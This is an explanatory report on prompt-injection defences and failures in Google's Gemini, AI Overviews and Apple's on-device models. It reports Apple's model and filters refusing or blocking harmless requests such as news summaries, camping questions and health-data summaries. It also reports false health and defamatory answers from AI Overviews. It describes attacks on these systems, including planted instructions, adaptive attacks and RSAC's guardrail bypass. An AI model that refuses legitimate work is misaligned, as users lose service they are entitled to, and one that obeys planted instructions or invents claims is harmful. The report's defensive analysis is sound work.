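Google also uses such examples to train Gemini itself to carry out the user's request and ignore commands in the material it reads. Google calls this model hardening. Like any retraining, it affects every product that runs the new version. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often and that routine use has not suffered, but gives no success rates.

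The other defences are outside the model. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described classifiers, separate models that scan emails and files for planted instructions before Gemini uses the content. If a classifier finds any, Gemini leaves out the suspicious item or gives no answer, and Google tells users in its help pages to expect a warning. But a single bad message can then leave someone without a summary of their inbox.

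One classifier can protect many products, but only if each product sends its material through it and it can recognise attacks in that kind of material. The Hacker News reported that Or Yair, who co-wrote the calendar study, later got past Google's improved defences through Android phone notifications. Google fixed this by improving the classifier on its own servers, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, dates the repair to November 2025. Having a central classifier made the repair easy to distribute, but it had not protected notifications before then.

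Google also adds text around outside material, reminding the model to keep to the user's task. Every product can use the same wording, but each has to add it when assembling the text for the model. Like Microsoft's hidden instructions, the reminders work only when the model follows them.

To prevent data leaks, Gemini does not display images from outside addresses. Google says this blocks the image-based method that EchoLeak used against Copilot. Google also removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers, using Safe Browsing, its existing list of dangerous websites. Products can share both rules, but every place that displays an answer has to apply them. The rules cover only answers shown on a screen. In the calendar study, the data leaked when Gemini opened the phone's browser, which no image filter would have prevented.

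Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. The products share this confirmation system, but someone has to decide which actions are risky enough to need it. Asking too often would teach people to agree without reading. Confirmation also can't protect users from a false warning in a summary, because there is no action to confirm.

By 2026 Google had put many of its fixed rules under one system, which Gavish calls the Policy Engine. It controls which tools Gemini may use, which it may use in sequence, and how it treats links. Engineers can change these settings centrally, much faster than they can retrain a model. They can also block a specific attack by its text pattern, although a small change in wording may defeat the block. The engine protects a new feature only if the feature's developers connect its tools to the engine.

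Google's approach therefore needs both central teams and product teams. Google has too many products to design a separate defence for every feature, and the central defences spare it most of that work. Product teams mostly have to connect their products to those defences, but a missed connection may go unnoticed until someone attacks the unprotected feature.

### How DeepMind tested Gemini

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the research behind the model hardening in May 2025 as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In its tests, Gemini handled a user's email and could send messages. The conversation already contained private information, such as a passport number, and one of the emails Gemini read came from an attacker. The attack succeeded if Gemini sent the attacker that information.

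The attacker did not know what the conversation contained, so the planted text had to work across many conversations. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* points out that this is harder than making a model produce an odd reply. It is also closer to a real attack, in which a stranger can email a victim but can't see what the victim has told Gemini.

The researchers used software to write the attacks. In one method, a second AI model proposed a text, received a score for how close Gemini had come to obeying it, and used the score to improve its next attempt. Outside attackers of Gmail don't get these scores, but the researchers provided them because a defence that survives only weak attacks may fail against strong ones.

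Gemini 2.5 was given adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples of attacks. In the 2025 results, it was harder to manipulate than Gemini 2.0, but strong attacks still succeeded in a large share of the tests. Adding defences outside the model reduced the success rate further.

The researchers also found that more capable models were not necessarily safer. A model that follows complicated instructions well can also follow an attacker's instructions well. Companies therefore can't assume that the next model will resist attacks better, and have to train and test for resistance separately each time they replace the model.

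### Why adaptive attacks do better than fixed ones

A fixed test runs the same list of attacks against every defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees what the defence does and changes the attack in response. Google DeepMind (2025) found that several defences did well in fixed tests and much worse in adaptive ones. These included spotlighting, which Microsoft also uses, and self-reflection, in which the model checks its own answer for signs of manipulation.

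The gap arises because whoever compiled the fixed list did not know which defence it would be used to test. If a filter recognises all 100 attacks on the list, their success rate is zero, but other wordings may still get through. An adaptive attacker searches for those wordings, and each failed attempt helps narrow the search. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks broke most of the twelve published defences they examined, many of which had seemed nearly perfect in their developers' own tests.

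Attackers gain more from this search when products share a model. They can experiment in their own accounts, where failures have few consequences, then try the successful text on people who use other products with the same model and filter. A fix to the shared model or filter reaches just as many products, so whichever side finds a weakness first has the advantage. This is why Google continuously runs automated attacks on its own products.

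Adaptive tests can exaggerate the real danger, because Google can limit attempts or close a suspicious account, and most criminals have less skill and patience than DeepMind's researchers. A fixed test is still useful for checking that an old flaw has not returned, but only an adaptive test gives an idea of what happens when a determined attacker keeps trying.

### Results for newer Gemini models

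Three sets of tests include later Gemini models or compare Gemini with its competitors. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people attempted 272,000 attacks against 13 models that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes attacks on agents that do legal work, such as attempts to make them redirect a confidential email or insert a damaging admission into a court filing. *INFUSE* (2026), the most recent of the three, covers 19 models.

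| Test | Gemini model | Attacks that succeeded | Comparison in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3% | GPT-5.2: 65.0% to 66.2%; Claude Opus 4.6: 9.5% to 12.5% |
| *INFUSE*, October 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 20.2% | Average of all models: 19.6% |
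| *INFUSE*, October 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 8.4% |

The tests used different tasks and attacks, so the rows do not show that Gemini got worse over time. Comparisons within a test are more informative. In the public competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of the 13 models, although it belongs to the generation that Google had trained to resist these attacks. The organisers found only a weak link between a model's ability and its resistance to attack, which supports DeepMind's earlier finding.

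If attempts were independent, an 8.5% success rate would give someone who made ten attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro a 59% chance of at least one success, compared with 5% against Claude Opus 4.5. The organisers also identified attack strategies that worked on several companies' models, so changing supplier would reduce the risk but not remove it.

The result for Gemini 3 Flash Preview comes from only 94 runs, so its margin of error is about plus or minus eight percentage points, and the model may be somewhat better or worse than average. Flash-Lite's rate is the highest that *INFUSE* reports. Companies often choose small, cheap models like Flash-Lite for features that run very often, such as summaries, and those features process a lot of text from strangers.

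Resisting an attack can also make an assistant worse at the user's task. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed few planted instructions in *INFUSE*, but its success rate on the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when an attack was present. An attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to stop the assistant from completing the task.

In the legal tests, changing the model affected vulnerability much more than changing the agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. The testers ran three of the models in two frameworks each. GPT-5.2 was vulnerable in 66.2% of cases in one and 65.0% in the other, GPT-5.4 in 58.1% and 59.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.5% and 12.5%. These results suggest that a model's weakness carries over from one product to another unless somebody adds defences around it.

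Google adds such defences in Workspace, but none of these tests included them. The figures therefore describe the model that Google supplies to its own teams and to outside developers, and the risk to a Gmail user should be lower. The tests also didn't cover Gemini 4, Google's current generation.

### How much the layers reduce harm

Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". DeepMind's results support this, as does Yair's success with notifications after Google had strengthened its defences, although Google also has an interest in saying so because it lowers expectations. It is more useful to ask how much harm the layers of defence prevent in the meantime.

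Suppose a model follows 20% of planted instructions and a filter misses 10% of them. If the two fail independently, 2% of attacks get past both. If the model also follows every instruction the filter misses, 10% get past both, and the model's training adds no protection beyond the filter's. Google's filters and its model are trained on variants of the same catalogued attacks, so they may well fail on some of the same attacks. The benefit of combining them probably lies between these two cases.

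Fixed rules fail for different reasons than trained defences do, such as an exit that nobody thought to close, so adding them to a trained defence helps more than adding a second trained defence. Díaz and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, recommend this combination for similar reasons. They also want strict limits on what an agent can do, which would reduce the damage even if all detection fails.

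Nassi and colleagues estimated that their recommended defences, including user confirmation and stricter separation between agents, would reduce the worst threats from critical to medium. They did not test this. They assumed that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, powerful computers and months of preparation, which gives an average likelihood score of 7 ÷ 6, or 1.17. That is just inside the "unlikely" range, which covers scores below 1.2. If one of the six scores were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, and the worst threats would rate as high.

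Willison agrees with Google that no single defence will solve the problem, but doubts that filters and similar measures are enough to deploy these systems responsibly. Whether they are enough depends partly on what the assistant can do. A defence that stops 95% of attacks might be acceptable for a tool that only summarises newsletters, where the user can check the original. It is much harder to accept for an assistant that can unlock a home or send private files, because a single failure may be irreversible.

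Google has the data to make this argument more precise. Gavish describes tests that attack Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps with each defence switched on and then off. Published results, especially from adaptive attacks, would show how much each defence contributes and whether some apps are less well protected than others. Without them, outsiders must infer the strength of the whole system from tests of the model alone and from the attacks that researchers choose to disclose.

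## AI answers in Google Search

Google Search shows Gemini's writing to people who only typed something into a search box. AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, the latest figure available. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that Google had since combined them with the conversational AI Mode in one search experience, so the difference between looking something up and talking to a chatbot is shrinking. Pichai also said in October that the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

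### From a query to an answer

Search first looks for relevant pages in Google's index, its stored record of the web. For a complicated question it may run several related searches at once, which Google calls "query fan-out". The ranking software that orders the ordinary links also helps choose the pages for the answer. A version of Gemini adapted for search reads material from those pages and writes a reply with links to some of them. Whether the user sees a generated answer depends on rules outside the model. Google says it shows one when its systems predict that the answer will add something to the links, and that it is more careful with subjects such as health.

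Any of these stages can go wrong. In May 2024, soon after AI Overviews launched in the United States, their answers included advice to put glue on pizza and to eat a small rock every day. The model had repeated its sources fairly faithfully, but the glue advice came from an old joke on the forum Reddit and the rock advice from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. In response, Google limited the use of satire and forum posts and showed answers for fewer kinds of query.

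### How a web page differs from an email

Someone who attacks a Gmail user needs the victim's email address, and each email reaches one inbox. An attacker who publishes a web page can influence the answers that any number of strangers receive, without knowing their addresses. The attacker can choose the subject but not who receives the answers.

The page also has to rank well in search, which is hard for a popular question with thousands of good pages competing. It is much easier for an obscure one, such as whether a small company has a history of complaints, where the model may have little else to read. A false statement in plain English may be enough to mislead the model, as the jokes of 2024 were, even if the page contains no planted instruction.

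An ordinary search answer does less damage than a hijacked email assistant could, because it has no access to a mailbox and so lacks the private data in Willison's lethal trifecta. The usual harm is that somebody believes something false. This may change, since Pichai also told investors that Google was adding agents to Search, along with "personal intelligence", which draws on the user's own data. A planted web page could then put private information at risk too, and Search would need the kind of protection that Google has built for Gemini in Workspace.

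People who open a chatbot have decided to consult one, while people who search get the answer whether they want it or not. A writer for PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* avoids AI Overviews by using a browser extension that hides them, which is more trouble than most people are likely to take. With this many readers, even a low error rate matters. If each of the 2.5 billion users saw one answer a month and one answer in a thousand contained a serious mistake, 2.5 million people a month would see a serious mistake. (The rate is invented for the example.)

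### How common planted instructions are

The best count of planted instructions comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Software searched the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, some of them in groups, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages.

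That is roughly one page in 120,000, and the pages came from only 285 sites. Site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions to visiting machines. Another 18% were in material that other people had supplied to a site, such as job advertisements, and under 2% were in comments and similar posts.

To learn more about the instructions' aims, the researchers added examples from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan computers connected to the internet. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 sites. Some instructions had more than one aim, so they appear in more than one row below.

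| Aim of the instruction | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or fill its output with nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
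| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Of the instructions' aims, promotion matters most for search. The promotional instructions include 542, all on two sites, to cite a particular source. Most of the other instructions were part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages. About 87% of all the instructions were invisible to human readers, so someone checking the page would usually not notice them.

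Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models followed the planted instructions. They picked 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed-source models, which their makers do not release for download.

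Models obeyed hidden instructions 3.9% of the time when software had reduced the page to plain text, compared with 1.1% when they received the page's underlying code, which shows that an instruction is hidden. But the code is so long that about a fifth of those trials ended in an error. Whoever builds a search product chooses the page format as well as the model, and so can make the same model easier or harder to mislead.

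These results suggest that successful attacks are much rarer than serious ordinary errors. If one page in 120,000 contains an instruction and models follow 1.6% of these instructions, a model will follow one about once in every 7.5 million pages it reads. If each user sees one answer a month and each answer draws on ten pages, models will read 25 billion pages a month and follow about 3,300 instructions, far fewer than the 2.5 million serious mistakes in the earlier example. The comparison is very rough because search does not pick pages at random. Instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an obscure query may be riskier than a common one.

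The count is also a minimum. The software looked for known phrases, so it would have missed unfamiliar wording, many instructions in other languages, and text inside images. A site could also show its instructions only to AI visitors and give the archive a page without them. Most of the instructions were crude, fixed text that nobody had refined against a particular model, unlike the adaptive attacks Google DeepMind used on Gemini. The 1.6% describes what was on the web in 2025 and would be a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve against a search engine.

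Google ran a similar scan of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It searched for typical phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and then had people review them. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests that AI systems stay away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments. Malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give a total. Both scans suggest that attackers had not yet made serious use of the method on the open web, although Google expects that to change as AI systems become more useful targets.

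### Wrong answers about health

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of AI Overviews on medical subjects. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that Google had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. No one had planted this advice. Specialists cited in Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) said it was the opposite of the standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying.

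Other answers gave misleading information about liver function tests. The normal range can depend on a person's sex and age and on the laboratory, so someone with serious liver disease could conclude from a bare list of numbers that they were well. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) adds that Google listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The charity Mind said that some answers about psychosis and eating disorders contained "very dangerous advice".

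The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, ran the same search more than once and got different answers that drew on different sources. This makes errors hard to check. A patient may see a mistake that a doctor can't reproduce an hour later, and a correct answer during a test is weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

Google disputed the findings. According to Search Engine Journal, it said that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the answers linked to reputable sources. It also said that the vast majority of AI Overviews were factual and about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that quotes a passage from one page. Even at equal accuracy, a generated answer would be harder to check, because it can blend several sources into a claim that none of them made, while a snippet shows the reader whose words it quotes.

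Neither the Guardian nor Google published an error rate. The Guardian's examples show that bad answers occur, but not how often. Google can measure accuracy on a representative sample of health queries, but said only that "the vast majority" of answers were accurate, which could mean 99.9% or 90%. Even 99.9% might not be good enough for advice to cancer patients.

About a week later, Google removed some of the answers, according to Gregory (2026) in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*. Edwards (2026), in *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws*, describes this as disabling specific queries. The disabled queries were about the normal range for liver blood tests. The newspaper still got AI answers when it typed in slightly different versions of those questions.

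Google removed the answers by changing the rules for when they appear, without changing the model. It can make such a change quickly, and doing so is worthwhile when an answer is dangerous. But people can ask about a liver test in hundreds of ways, and blocking answers to two of them doesn't affect the rest. To stop the error more widely, Google would have to improve how the model handles medical ranges or turn off answers for the whole subject, which would also remove the good ones.

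Google has also said that AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. Gregory found in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the company played down these warnings. A warning helps only if people read it before they act, and many searchers want a quick answer at the top of the page.

### Wolf River Electric and who is responsible

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Isanti, Minnesota, noticed late in 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, former customers said they had searched on Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River filed a defamation suit against Google in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025.

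According to the complaint, Google's answer cited numerous sources, none of which contained the claim. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes an account of one loss, in which a customer gave up a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive told them the story was false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

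Google has said publicly that mistakes can happen with any new technology and that it fixed this one quickly once it knew. In court, the two sides have mostly argued about where to hold the case. Google tried to move it to a federal court, which large companies often prefer, but missed the 30-day limit by filing 87 days after it received a letter that put the damages at $24.7 million. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the state court, which still had to decide whether Google had defamed anyone.

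Under Section 230, a US law, a website is generally not liable for information that somebody else provides. If a newspaper publishes a false story and Google links to it, the person harmed can sue the newspaper but usually not Google. A generated answer is different because Google's own software writes the sentences. *Can AI Libel You?* (Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, Hoover Institution, 2026) argues that Section 230 therefore does not protect AI-generated text.

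Google would have a better argument if its answer had closely repeated a false web page, since the information would then have come from someone else. But Wolf River says no source made the claim, which would largely rule out that argument. The case is also an unusually simple test of responsibility, because Google trained the model, built the search product and chose the pages. No other company shares the blame, and no web page's author does either if the complaint is right.

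Wolf River would still have to prove that Google was at fault. In American law, a public figure must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A private person or business usually has to show only carelessness. Volokh considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company seems not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost sales. (Product liability, which concerns defective products, follows other rules.)

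### Later rulings

In June 2026 the Munich Regional Court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two local publishers. When someone searched for either company together with the word "scam", the AI Overview wrongly connected it with fraud, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). According to PPC Land's description of the court record, the answer combined material from several sources under headings that none of them had used, including one on what victims could do. The judges concluded that this was an independent answer and not a list of search results.

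Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor, a journalist at the German broadcaster DW, the court rejected both points because the answer was complete in itself and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The court also ordered Google to pay 80% of the legal costs. The ruling is preliminary, and Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* that Google would appeal.

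If higher courts agree with the Munich court, Google will not be able to excuse a false statement in an answer by pointing to the links under it. That seems reasonable, since the answer is meant to save people from reading the links. Google could reply that it cannot guarantee that every sentence is true, so the rule would make it withdraw useful answers about companies with real complaints against them.

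American courts have let two similar cases continue. In one, James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, sued Google over AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence for murder. One answer cited Wikipedia, but Keene's complaint says the article contained no such claim. The software may have confused him with Larry Hall, the prisoner he befriended for the FBI, who is serving a life sentence. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of the case to proceed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

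The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware because its AI products falsely described him as a criminal. The case concerns Google's AI generally, not search answers in particular. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that the court had refused to dismiss it. At this stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the plaintiff's account is true, and Delaware's standard is unusually easy to meet, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google is liable.

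Google had been warned in two of these cases. The Munich publishers sent it a formal legal letter, and a search on 10 February 2026 still produced a similar answer. Keene says that false statements about him continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had complained. Google can't fix an error by correcting a single article, as a newspaper can, because the model writes a new answer for each search. If Google blocks one query, the same claim may still appear for another, as with the liver tests. If courts decide that a warning obliges Google to keep the claim from appearing at all, the company will need a way to check its answers about a person or business, however users word the question.

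## Apple's shared model inside third-party apps and Siri

Apple builds a language model into its devices and lets other developers' apps send it requests, so a diary or fitness app written by one programmer can use the same model as Apple's own writing features. This splits the work between Apple and other companies, whereas Google trains the model, chooses the pages and publishes the answer for an AI Overview. Apple also uses its models in Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, which can search a person's messages, emails and photos.

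### One on-device model for every app

Apps reach the model through the Foundation Models framework, the part of the operating system that passes on their requests and returns the replies. *Foundation Models Framework* (2025) quotes Apple's launch statement, which promised developers a model that works offline and costs them nothing to run. That helps small developers most. MacStories' *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts* describes Chronicling, an app by Rebecca Owen that lets people log a cup of coffee by typing an ordinary sentence. Without Apple's model, Owen would have had to include one in the app, which makes the download larger, or pay for a cloud model and send it what her users typed. Activas, by Brian Hough, uses the framework to answer questions about the user's health data.

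The on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, while the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have hundreds of billions. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, confirms that Apple's Writing Tools use the same on-device model. The speakers recommend it for summarising, sorting and rewriting text, and advise against relying on it for arithmetic, computer code or facts. When one speaker asked it for popular bagel flavours, it wrongly described a plain bagel as having a long list of toppings.

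An app sends the model instructions, which the developer writes to set the model's job, and prompts, which may contain whatever the user types. Apple trained the model to prioritize instructions over prompts and tells developers never to put users' words or other untrusted text in the instructions. The speakers concede that even careful instructions are "not bulletproof".

Apple also puts guardrails on the model's input and output. An input filter checks the instructions, prompts and tool calls. An output filter checks the reply, and should catch harmful text even if someone writes a prompt that gets past the input filter. Developers get both filters without building anything, but Apple describes them as only the first layer and expects developers to add protections that suit their app, such as an allergy warning in a recipe generator.

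Since iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's software, the framework has also covered models that run outside the device. According to *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute*, an app can switch to a larger Apple model on a server by changing one line of code, and it can use other companies' models through the same framework. Heise's *Apple releases large cloud model for free to smaller developers* reports that Apple charges nothing for the cloud models under certain conditions. People who use such an app may not know whose model wrote the reply. Even developers can find it hard to tell which of Apple's own models is running. In June 2026, one complained in the *Apple Intelligence* section of Apple's developer forum that there was no clear way to confirm this.

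### The 2026 models and what Google contributed

The five models Apple announced in June 2026 share an initial foundation but differ greatly in size and purpose. The server models run on Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can store or read the data in a user's request.

| Model | Where it runs | What Apple built it for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Everyday text tasks; it has 3 billion parameters and succeeds the 2025 model |
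| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices | Speech and images as well as text; it has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | Fast answers to larger requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Servers with NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that use tools |

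Apple says that it custom-built the family "in collaboration with Google". Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, gave more detail in a talk for journalists, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*. He said that Apple had trained the four models that run on its own chips with proprietary data and reinforcement learning, and had refined them with the outputs of Google's best Gemini models. In this method, called distillation, a company trains its own model on a strong model's answers. Google also hosts the computers that run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, and Apple did the first stage of training on TPUs, which are chips that Google designs.

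Press coverage often shortens this to the claim that Siri AI is Gemini. Fortune (2026) described a January agreement to bring Google's AI into Apple's products, and *Apple Rolls Out Siri AI Across Eight Apps* (Faisal, 2026) describes the new Siri as "powered by Google's models". Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told the journalists that Apple doesn't use any of the models Google deploys to its customers, any of the Gemini app's code, or Google Search as its source of knowledge. For questions about current events, Siri AI uses Apple's own World Knowledge Service.

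Some doubt remains about the origin of AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Subramanya described how the other four models were trained, but MacRumors quotes him saying only that the fifth is similar in quality to the best Gemini models. Bloomberg reports that Apple's largest model derives from a licensed version of Gemini. This could therefore be true without contradicting Federighi, if Google built that version for Apple and deploys it to nobody else. The evidence supports saying that Siri AI runs on Apple's models, which Google helped build, and that one of them may be much more closely related to Gemini than the rest.

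An attack developed against Gmail's assistant would be more likely to work on Siri AI if both ran the same model. The model distilled from Gemini may share some of Gemini's behaviors, but it has its own weights and safety tuning, so an attack that works on Gemini might fail against it.

Apple has published little that would let outsiders compare the safety of its models. In its announcement, Apple reports that human graders preferred the new AFM 3 Core's text on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3%. It also says that the latest models "show significant progress" on safety, but does not report how often attacks succeed or harmless requests fail.

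### RSAC's attack and its repair

RSAC, the organisation behind the security industry's RSAC Conference, attacked the on-device model in 2025. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that RSAC's researchers got past Apple's two filters and the model's safety tuning, and made the model produce a result they chose. The attack worked in 76% of tests with 100 random prompts. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the true rate could be nearer two-thirds, which would still mean the defences failed most of the time.

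The 76% measures control over the model's output, not theft of data. RSAC argued that an attacker could also misuse whatever the app could access, such as health records in the fitness app SmartGym or family videos in the editing app VLLO, but it did not report stealing anything from either. An attacker would also need a way to get text into the model's input, which is easy if the app summarises web pages but hard if it reads only its owner's workout log.

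RSAC estimated that 100,000 to more than 1 million people were already using exposed apps. It counted the App Store reviews of apps that Apple had promoted by September 2025 as using the on-device model. It then estimated the number of downloads by assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write a review, and estimated how many of those downloads were recent enough to include the AI features.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the apps had 10,000 reviews between them and that half of their downloads were recent enough to count. If 5% of customers write reviews, there were 200,000 downloads and the estimate is 100,000. If 0.5% do, there were 2 million downloads and the estimate is 1 million. The tenfold range comes entirely from not knowing what share of customers write reviews. The method could also undercount, because it left out every app that Apple had not promoted, or overcount, because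 it may have counted someone with three of the apps three times and included people who had stopped using them.

RSAC believed that at least 200 million devices could run Apple's models by December 2025, so even the upper figure of one million would be only about one for every 200 devices. The estimate describes an early stage, when few apps used the framework. Each app that has adopted it since would have added to the number at risk from a flaw like this one.

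Sharing a guardrail affected both how exposed the apps were to attack and how flaws could be fixed. One method of attack could work against every app. Because the model works offline, an attacker could practise on their own phone, where Apple would have less chance of noticing repeated attempts than Google has with a cloud service. But few small developers could build filters as good as Apple's, and some would probably have built none, so many apps might have been easier to attack if each had needed its own.

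RSAC reported the flaw to Apple on 15 October 2025 and says Apple strengthened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* relies on RSAC for this claim. RSAC had seen no sign that criminals had used the method.

The repair required nothing from app developers, who could not have made it themselves because only Apple can change the filters. Unlike Microsoft's fixes to Copilot, it protected customers only after they installed an update. Besides updating, the only precaution RSAC could suggest was avoiding apps that combine the on-device model with sensitive data.

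### Harmless requests that fail

Developers have complained since the first test versions in 2025 that Apple's protections also stop harmless requests. A request can fail in two places. In a guardrail block, a filter outside the model classifies the text as unsafe and the framework returns an error. In a refusal, the filters let the text through but the model declines, often with a short apology. The user gets no answer in either case. The difference matters to developers because Apple lets them loosen the filters but not the model's safety tuning.

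Most of the early complaints were about blocked requests. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a long thread on Apple's developer forum, the developer of a news-reading app wrote that the framework rejected many political articles from mainstream outlets such as Politico, and any article about someone dying. Another developer, working on a camping assistant, had more than half of all prompts blocked, including questions about purifying water and where to put a tent. Someone else could not get the capital of France or any other real country they tried, although the model gave answers for the fictional Gondor and Westeros. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, the text that caused the problem was about *Murderbot*, a television series Apple produces.

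These filters seem to have reacted to words or subjects regardless of how the app was using them. A news summary has to mention deaths, and a diary may have to mention crime. One developer's own journal entries about an attack on a friend set off the filter. The problem would be worse for an app that looks for signs of distress in order to display a crisis line, because the entries it most needs to read are also the most likely to be blocked.

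Apple's answer is a looser setting for apps that transform existing text, for example by summarising or rephrasing it. This is sensible because the user already has the article, so a summary adds little danger. *Safety and Best Practices*, a guide for developers, explains that the setting does not disable safety altogether and that the model may still refuse. An Apple engineer overstated the setting's effect when recommending it in the thread as a way to "turn the guardrails off".

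The setting also applies only to plain-text replies. Many apps need structured output, in which the model fills in named fields that the app can turn into buttons, cards or tables, and for these replies the filters stay at their normal strength. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes this problem in a snooker app being built on a test version of iOS 27. The filters blocked a question about the player Judd Trump, probably because he shares a surname with the American president. With the looser setting, the model answered correctly in plain text, using verified data from the developer's server. But the app needed structured output to display a player card, and the filters still blocked the name there.

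#### Refusals by the model

The looser setting did not help with a more serious failure in a health app. In another forum thread, *Foundation Models*, the app's developer wrote that it turned users' own glucose and menstrual-cycle data into short summaries that contained no medical advice. This had worked on iOS 26 since early 2026. On the second test version of iOS 27, the model refused every request, although the device, code and prompts were the same. Two features the developer had built differently both failed.

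This is the clearest of the forum reports because it comes close to a controlled comparison. Only Apple's software had changed, and the error showed that the refusal came from the model rather than the filter. The prompts contained words such as "progesterone" and "diabetes", so the developer suspected that the new model avoided medical language in general. A second developer, who was writing a journaling app, ran identical code on iOS 26 and the iOS 27 test version and reported the same pattern.

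However, test versions often contain faults that have nothing to do with safety. *Foundation Models are broken in iOS 27 Beta* reports that the on-device model in the fourth test version searched for tools that did not exist and sometimes responded that it could not generate text. In *Sensitive Content Error When Using Foundation Models*, a request for a list of American states returned an error about sensitive content. Errors may also be mislabelled. *How to fix guardRailViolationError with Foundation Models on XCode 26* (2025) traces one guardrail error to a mismatch between two language settings, which had stopped the computer from downloading the model, so rewriting the prompts would not have fixed it.

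Refusals also increased in released versions of iOS 26. In *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, one developer reported refusals even when the app asked only for a yes or no, and another saw the rate jump from almost zero to roughly 30% of requests. At that rate, an app that needs five replies to finish a task would finish only about 17% of tasks, assuming refusals are independent. The maker of Spatial Agents, a published app, wrote in *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics* that the model now rejected almost every subject, including "MIT Innovation", and that the app had become useless.

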